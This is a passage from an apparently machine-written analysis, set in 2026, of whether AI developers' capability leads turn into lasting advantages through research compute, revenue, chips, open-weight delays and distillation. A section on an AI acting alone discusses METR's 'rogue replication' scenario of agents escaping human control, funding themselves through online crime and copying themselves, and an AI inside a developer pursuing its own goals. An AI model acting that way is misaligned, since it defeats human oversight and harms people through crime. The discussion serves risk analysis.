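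The version with large experiments is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed. That version also has training compute on both sides of its equation, which makes a close fit more likely. However, accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were all that mattered.

#### Davidson's replies

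Davidson published several replies to the general argument a few months before Whitfill and Wu's test. Estimates from other industries usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

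Given time, people also reorganise their work to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Over the long run, economies behave as though ρ were close to 0. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks, for example by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and learning more from small ones. They could also focus on the improvements that need the least compute.

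More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count, and more efficient algorithms also make the largest models more capable, which raises the standard for a useful experiment. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

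Gundlach's findings weaken that reply. If larger training runs produced much of the measured gain in efficiency, progress could have looked steady even while a shortage of large experiments was making new ideas harder to find. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below 10 and fairly implausible that it is below 30. This estimate is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion, but with a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. Even at ρ = −0.2, progress speeds up tenfold, which could turn a lead of a few months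 into a gap of several years of ordinary progress.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise by at least a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI gives about 15 per cent for a similar amount of software progress, so they disagree less than a reader would expect from their arguments.

#### How research compute adds to a lead

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a company whose AI makes its researchers more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for the extra chips, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent.

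The same exponents imply that doubling research compute would make software progress about 1.37 times as fast. If efficiency would otherwise rise three- to tenfold a year, the leader would at first gain an extra 2.6 to 5.5 ECI points a year, provided nobody copied its methods. Doubling training compute would add 4.5 points once. Doubling research compute could therefore create a larger lead than doubling training compute within two years, although the yearly gain would shrink as ideas became harder to find.

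#### An experiment that could decide it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, but companies could reduce the cost by using AI systems instead of human researchers.

Suppose every team has the same chips and tries to make language model training more efficient, but some teams have 100 times as many AI researchers. The larger teams should progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2, and about 4 times as fast if it is −0.4. If extra researchers are useless without more experiments, the larger teams should progress no faster. Teams would have to check every improvement in a large training run, since some would work only in small ones.

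The company could then test which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right by asking the teams for improvements that work on a model with ten times as much training compute, without giving them more chips for experiments. If the teams progressed almost as fast as before, small experiments would be enough, and a follower with plenty of AI researchers could make up for having fewer chips. If they progressed much more slowly, every increase in the size of the leading models would make it harder for a follower with few chips to do useful research.

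## How fast capability turns into money and chips

A developer can pay for more chips with sales revenue, loans, or money from selling shares. The investment loop helps a leader pull away only if its better model brings in more money than rivals can raise from these sources, and if the leader turns that money into working chips before rivals catch up.

### Did the better model win the money?

Anthropic's revenue has grown every quarter in 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Williams, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

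Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. The nearest figure is for Google Cloud. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. That total includes ordinary cloud computing and sales of Google's own AI chip systems. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) describes the chip system sales as a meaningful part of the growth. So Google earns money from the AI boom even when customers prefer a rival's model.

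Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. This growth suggests that capability brings in money, but Anthropic also had a different strategy from OpenAI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers and warned that the lead could be fleeting.

The third quarter is a better test because the relative quality of the models changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's growth recovered at the same time. Customers therefore seem to respond to model quality within months, which supports the premise, but they seem to respond just as quickly when a rival catches up.

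OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, so its recovery wasn't due only to better models. Mowshowitz mentions seasonal demand and Anthropic's data retention rules as other possible causes of the slowdown, and Williams thinks demand for some of Anthropic's products may be nearly saturated.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in quarterly revenue grew from about $4.9 billion to $6.8 billion, but the ratio of their revenues fell slightly, from 1.73 to 1.68. These ratios are too high because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

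After the first quarter, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it could no longer gain by taking customers from OpenAI. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose 46 per cent, a yearly rate of about 4.6-fold. Growth has returned to its 2025 pace, though one quarter doesn't settle Todd's question.

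### Money from investors

Investors speed up the loop by paying for chips in advance because they expect revenue later. This lets a company grow faster than it could if it paid for every chip out of past sales. The table compares the companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 with the money they raised by selling shares between May and November.

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit or loss | Money from new shares |
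|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | about $1.8 billion profit | $182.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss | at least $11 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit | $84.8 billion |

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May. Its stock market debut in November brought in about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). The total is five and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

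Anthropic does not need this money to cover current costs. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, according to a summary of its share filing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, because it rents nearly all its computing power. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025.

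The investors' money supports Anthropic's commitments to buy computing. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of them by value. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over five years, Tully's $630 billion would be $126 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Annual revenue would reach that amount within six months if it grew by 45 per cent a quarter, and in about 20 months if it grew by 10 per cent. A leader that orders chips on this scale gains a lot if its growth continues, but is in serious trouble if customers leave.

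OpenAI relies on investors for much more of its current spending. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, so revenue covered 38 per cent of its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered 48 per cent.

As a result, OpenAI spent more than Anthropic despite having less revenue. OpenAI's costs for the quarter were about $20.9 billion and Anthropic's about $15 billion. These costs include wages and marketing as well as chips, so they don't measure compute, but they are evidence against the idea that resources automatically go to whichever developer sells most. Investors were discussing a value of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI when Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion. That would value OpenAI at nearly 90 per cent as much as Anthropic, with 60 per cent of the revenue.

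Investors have limited patience. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A few more shortfalls of that size could leave a developer that is behind unable to buy chips, even if its models were good.

Google's main advantage is the income from businesses that predate its AI. Search alone earned $63.4 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has also listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some lasting beyond 2031. The cash Alphabet brings in no longer covers its spending. In the third quarter, $9.1 billion more went out than came in, and its shares fell by more than 11 per cent after it announced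 the results.

In 2026, better models brought in money, but so did advertising, price cuts, well-chosen customers and persuasive plans. In the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, *y* measures how strongly a single firm's income responds to capability. These figures suggest that *y* is high when a developer moves ahead of its rivals, and that the effect can reverse a few months later.

### From money to working chips

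Money doesn't add to compute until someone has made the chips and built a data centre to run them. Sytsma estimates that a new chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre project 1.25 to 5.5 years. The two delays add together when every existing plant is already busy, but otherwise an existing plant can make the chips for a new data centre.

A finished data centre building doesn't provide compute immediately. Epoch AI, which tracks large American data centres through satellite images and permits, assumes that fitting out the inside, installing the racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is complete. The wait is longer if the power supply or cooling isn't ready. Local opposition can also delay a site before construction starts, and by November 2026 OpenAI was campaigning to improve voters' opinion of data centres.

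The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, doubling every seven months. Construction delays therefore reduce the share of world capacity that a new data centre provides. Suppose a developer orders one equal to 10 per cent of the world's present AI computing capacity. If it opens after 1.25 years, the fastest time in Sytsma's range, and the trend continues, it will provide only a little over 2 per cent of the world's capacity by then. A developer that wants a larger share has to base its order on the capacity it expects the world to have several years ahead.

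Anthropic's contracts show how long it can take to turn revenue into chips. According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic arranged in April 2026 to use about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, which the chip company Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. A surge in revenue in early 2026 therefore affects Anthropic's computing power through 2031. If capability leads last only months, much of the hardware bought with the revenue from a lead will arrive after the lead has ended.

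Renting existing chips is faster. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use two large computing clusters. But SpaceX also owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Part of the leader's compute therefore depends on a competitor's willingness to keep supplying it. Anthropic's spending also makes competitors richer. Google, which develops its own models, sells Anthropic computing power and was one of the companies that bought Anthropic shares in November.

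### One buyer's gain, another's loss

Over a few months, the number of chips in the world is nearly fixed, so a developer can get more only if someone else gets fewer. When the leader outbids the follower, the leader gains chips and the follower loses them. Suppose the leader has 30 of every 100 chips and the follower has 20. If the leader outbids the follower for 10 of those 20, it goes from having 1.5 times as many chips as the follower to having 4 times as many. If it gets 10 newly made chips instead, it has only twice as many.

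A chip shortage also means that some extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more chips. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30 per cent a year. At the higher price, a developer that doubles its budget gets 54 per cent more chips, and one with the same budget gets 23 per cent fewer. If all developers double their budgets while the supply is fixed, they get no more chips than before.

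A leader with the most money should win such an auction. In Sytsma's model, scarce hardware can then protect its lead if the leader can turn income into hardware quickly enough. However, most chips are not for sale in any given month. Companies that signed long contracts or built data centres before the shortage keep what they have, however good their models are. A shortage therefore favours companies that planned ahead, including Google, whose advertising income let it build early.

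#### Moving chips to different work

A developer can get more AI research labour without buying anything by changing what its existing chips do. In the six months to July 2026, OpenAI increased the share of its research compute running coding agents 100-fold, which means the share doubled about every 27 days. Increasing its number of chips 100-fold would have taken nearly four years at the rate the world's chip stock was growing.

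OpenAI can't keep raising the agents' share of its chips for long. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and OpenAI could repeat the increase only if the share was still below 1 per cent afterwards. The extra chips also come from other research. If OpenAI took them from experiments, it now has more agents proposing ideas and fewer chips to test them on, so the gain depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute.

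A follower can also move its chips to this use, and it has more to gain if few of its chips are there already. Moving chips therefore gives a lasting lead only to a developer with better agents than its rivals. A temporary lead may still matter, because it arrives in weeks, before rivals or regulators could see signs of it in sales or construction.

### A growing share of the world economy

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. It would eventually need all the world's output, and people would stop paying long before that. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth among the things that may limit compute in future.

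Sytsma considers annual spending of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. Ten per cent would resemble wartime mobilisation, and is comparable to total spending by American state and local governments. Gerut reports that the largest technology companies are spending $2 trillion over two years, which is already about 1 per cent of world output a year.

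If chip prices fall by 30 per cent a year, as they used to, spending has to grow about 2.3-fold a year for computing capacity to grow 3.3-fold. At that rate, spending would rise from 1 per cent of world output to 10 per cent in less than three years. If spending grew only 1.5-fold a year, the increase Alphabet plans for 2027, the same rise would take between five and six years.

Once spending reached its limit, computing capacity could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the economy expanded. If chip prices fell by 30 per cent a year and the economy did not grow, the same budget would buy 1.43 times as much capacity each year as the year before. Capacity would then double about every two years instead of every seven months.

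This limit rises if the economy grows. If AI doubled world output, 10 per cent of it would buy twice as many chips, and this feedback would make the investment loop self-sustaining. So the present growth in compute has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

The limit also doesn't prevent one developer from pulling ahead, because it applies to the industry's total. A leader with a fifth of the chips could still take some of the other four fifths. If the total has almost stopped growing, a developer grows mainly by taking share from others, and the contest becomes closer to the auction for a fixed supply.

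### An AI that starts with a million dollars

An AI system acting on its own has no investors, customers or credit history. If it started with $1 million, it would have to double its money 17 times to reach $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, when it filed to sell shares. If it started with $1,000, it would need ten more doublings.

The time these 17 doublings take depends on the growth rate, so the table compares several rates. Revenue differs from wealth, but Anthropic's revenue is a useful comparison because Todd thinks its growth in the first three months of 2026 was probably the fastest ever for a company of its size.

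| Rate of growth | Time to double | Time from $1 million to $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 17 months |
| Anthropic in the first three months of 2026 (81-fold a year) | 1.9 months | 2.7 years |
| Anthropic from early 2025 to early 2026 (14-fold a year) | 3.2 months | 4.5 years |
| Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 (45 per cent a quarter) | 5.6 months | 8 years |
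| Doubling every year | 12 months | 17 years |

If chip prices hold steady, an actor has to double its money about every seven months to keep the same share of the world's growing computing capacity. An AI that doubled its money once a year would lose share even as it became very rich.

#### Could it double every month?

Doubling an AI's money every month looks easy on paper. Todd estimates that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $2 an hour and that one chip can run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. An AI that spends all its money on renting chips each month would double it if every $2 brought in $4. Each worker would then need to earn 40 cents an hour, compared with about $50 for a typical American office worker.

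But anyone can rent the same chips and run a similar model. If an AI worker that costs 20 cents an hour could easily earn 40 cents, companies would rent more chips to do the same, until competition lowered the price of the work or raised the price of the chips. Todd expects chip prices to move towards the value of the work one more AI worker can do. An AI acting alone can keep a large profit margin only if it can do something that other people's AI can't or won't do.

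The last few doublings would probably also take longer than the first few, because of the number of chips involved. Todd guesses that the world's chips in early 2026 could do the work of about 100 million such workers, which implies some 10 million H100s. At $2 an hour, $131 billion would rent 7.5 million H100s for a year, which would be about a seventh of the world's supply even after 17 more months of growth. Nobody could rent that many without raising the price and attracting a great deal of attention.

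#### Evidence from small businesses

Experiments with AI-run businesses have involved much smaller sums. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began with about $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month, partly because the model sold goods below cost and customers talked it into discounts. A second round with newer models and better tools mostly avoided losses.

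Simulations have produced better results. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The best models of early 2026 finished with around $8,000, which is four doublings. At that rate, 17 doublings would take a little over four years. However, a vending machine business can't make use of a million dollars, and the simulated market doesn't contain rival AI systems pursuing the same strategy.

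Today's models are considerably more capable than the ones in these experiments, so the results are poor evidence of what an AI could earn now and more useful for showing what goes wrong. The shop failed because the model misjudged people and prices, not because it worked too slowly, and more copies of the same model would have made the same mistakes.

METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" considered AI agents that escape human control, obtain money, rent computers and run copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, and treated online crime as a likely source of income. But this finding doesn't establish how fast they would grow. Crime can bring in money faster than honest work at first, but banks, police and chip owners respond as the losses mount, and an AI that loses its accounts has to start again.

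Monthly doubling for a year and a half would therefore be far beyond anything a business or experiment has shown. A few doublings at that speed, starting from a small sum, are much more plausible. An AI that doesn't have to start small may be more worrying. An AI that already does research for a leading developer uses that developer's chips every day, without having to earn or steal anything. If it also pursued its own goals, its resources would grow as fast as the company's.

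### Signs that the loop is tightening

The best single indicator would be the leader's share of the world's new computing capacity. A leader gains on everyone else combined only if its compute grows more than 3.3-fold a year, however large its contracts are. Outsiders can estimate that share only roughly, because developers rent chips from one another and seldom disclose how many they use.

The loop depends less on investors' confidence if sales pay for a growing share of the leader's new chips, so Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute costs is worth following. The ratio has to stay well above 1 as the large contracts take effect and the company pays for much more compute than it did in the second quarter of 2026. But a high ratio at a company short of chips may only mean that it can't serve all its customers.

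In 2026, Anthropic's growth slowed within about a quarter of its models losing ground to rivals. If a leader's share of revenue instead held steady the next time a rival released a better model, that would mean its customers had become harder for rivals to win over, and that a short lead in capability was turning into a longer lead in revenue.

If chip rental prices keep rising while supply grows quickly, AI work is probably becoming more valuable, and developers can justify buying more chips. Speculation can also push prices up, so rising prices are stronger evidence of AI's growing value if the companies renting the chips are profitable.

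Epoch AI measures how long data centres take to get their first power and then to reach a gigawatt, which shows how quickly money becomes compute. Shorter times would speed up the loop for every developer that can raise the money. They would widen the leader's lead only if its share of the new capacity also rose.

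## How long leads have lasted

Data centres take so long to build that a lead in capability usually has to last more than a year before it can become a lead in chips. Leads between released models have been shorter. First place has changed hands every few weeks or months, and the best American models have been about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

### Changes at the top

Epoch AI's scores show how first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed between November 2025 and May 2026. Each margin in the table is the new model's lead over the best released model from any other developer.

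| Release date | New top model | Developer | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 0.6 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 2.7 |

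Google held first place for 23 days, OpenAI for 70, and Google again for 14. OpenAI then stayed ahead until at least late May, when the data end. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate, the largest margin equals about three months of progress and the smallest about two weeks.

Most of these margins are too small to establish who was ahead. For example, the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (about 156 to 167) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (154 to 165) largely overlap. A model's score can also differ slightly between data from different months, as new benchmark results come in.

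According to data in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), another index had a different leader by 17 June. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of hard benchmarks. First place depends partly on timing, though, because companies choose when to release their models.

### Closed and open-weight models

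Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best closed models roughly measures how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI estimates that this delay averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It re-estimates both models' scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. This rule favours the open-weight model. If the open-weight model's central score has to be higher instead, the average delay is six months.

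The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Later measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in particular skills were also at least four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

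The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. The longer figure is probably the better guide to a decisive lead, because AI research consists largely of problems that aren't in any benchmark.

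Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the era of AI agents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

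That trend is drawn from three eras, and it measures how long followers take to match a fixed model while the leaders release newer ones. Over the same two eras, the average time between major releases fell from 120 days to 51, so the delay grew from about two releases to about three. Each release may be a smaller step than it used to be, but followers can match old models faster without getting closer to the newest one.

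### American and Chinese models

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model had the same score, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

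Those data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's later scores show that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, surpassed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, eight months after GPT-5's release. These delays and the open-weight figures largely measure the same gap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

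Some reports measure the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. These percentages can't be converted into months. Two models that score near full marks on most tests will have a small percentage gap, however much they differ on harder work.

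Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the difficulty. It came out in July 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Kimi K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, suggest it had caught up. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that it may beat Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

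### How methods reach followers

To catch up, a follower may need to know little more than that something works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this case and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

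Publication can't remove the delay completely. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would advance during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more on compute for experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works. Leaders also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

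Staff who change jobs can take unpublished methods with them immediately, but nobody has measured well how much this shortens leads. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, and others have gone the opposite way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leading companies may therefore gain more from staff moves than they lose.

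Theft could be the fastest channel, since copying a finished model's files requires no research. It is also the hardest to measure, because a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year. Documents like these are less immediately useful to a rival than a finished model.

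A developer can start training on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation, as soon as the rival sells access to its model. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But much less of the ability transfers if the smaller model is very small. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and answers 71.5 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters gets 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion gets 33.8 per cent.

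Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach a similar level with several times less compute. That would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. As an illustration, if distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a quarter, it would offset 9 of the 15 ECI points that a tenfold advantage in training compute provides. The remaining 6 points are about five months of progress, which is close to the measured delays.

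### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts did not think distillation alone explained Chinese progress, and that they also pointed to more efficient development.

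Two months later, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) described increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Distillation could make American limits on chip sales less effective, because a developer can gain some of a model's abilities without the compute used to train it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

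Researchers disagree along similar lines about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from leading models are very useful for giving a new model its first reasoning skills, but argues that Chinese progress wouldn't stop or slow substantially without them. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that Chinese companies can't afford to use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, and wouldn't gain much if they could. By contrast, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers the influence of distillation plausibly significant, and easier to reduce than that of other channels.

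Kimi K3 partly supports the sceptics. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone can't easily explain the small gap between K3 and the best American models. Moonshot also had only 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3, which is very little time to collect Fable 5's outputs and train on them, though it could have used earlier Claude models.

A cut in access to American models would be a better test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* mentions confident predictions that delayed or limited American releases will end large-scale distillation. If Chinese progress slows within a few months of such a change while the chip supply stays the same, distillation must have mattered a great deal.

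The answer also affects how useful past delays are for predicting future ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A follower that depends on the leader's outputs may stay about seven months behind whether the leader moves quickly or slowly. A steady delay therefore doesn't show that the follower could keep up if the leader stopped sharing its models.

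### The hidden gap

All these measurements compare released models, so they measure a *public gap*. The *hidden gap* is the gap between developers' best internal models. It equals the public gap plus the time the leader waits before releasing its model, minus the time the follower waits.

OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They calculate that 114 days passed between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If a follower released a model matching Fable 5 four months after Fable 5's release, and had finished training that model one month earlier, the hidden gap between the end of Mythos's training and the end of the follower's would be nearly seven months.

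Cloutier and colleagues point out that such waits are not new, and these two examples suggest that they have become shorter. But when progress is faster, a shorter wait can mean a larger difference in capability. At its usual pace, the best public score rises by about 4 points in 114 days. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on the company's version of the index, which would be about 9 points over the same period.

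Companies also disclose less than they used to. Google at first showed users its Gemini models' reasoning but later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its research because it could help competitors. Some developers of open models, including Meta and Alibaba, have shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If this continues, developers that are behind will have less to copy, and outsiders will have less data for measuring leads.

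Other pressures could widen the gap. Epoch AI expects American data centres to grow quickly while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese developers back. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. The software loop could also increase the leaders' advantage, even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

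*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organisations, so comparisons of generally available models missed the jump.

### What rivals did in the same period

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, so part of the change may not be specific to Anthropic.

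As another check, the table compares Epoch AI's scores for each developer's best released model in mid-2025 and in early 2026.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 13 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.7) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | 15 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (144.7) | Claude Opus 4.7 (156.2) | 16 points |
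| Best Chinese model | Qwen3-235B (145.8) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 8 points |

Anthropic improved fastest, but it started about 5 points behind OpenAI and ended about 3 behind. Its publicly visible acceleration looked more like catching up than pulling ahead. The comparison leaves out Mythos Preview, so it can't rule out a growing hidden lead.

The Chinese models fell further behind, from about 4 points below GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025 to nearly 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro the following April. Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's newest models then seem to have narrowed the gap somewhat. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle of this kind, in which one company finds a major new method and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. It is normal for the gap to widen once in such a cycle.

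### Three earlier leads

Britain's lead in textile machinery began with inventions such as Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame, patented in 1769. Parliament banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of the workers who understood them. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left for the United States anyway, and by the end of 1790 he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and most of the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

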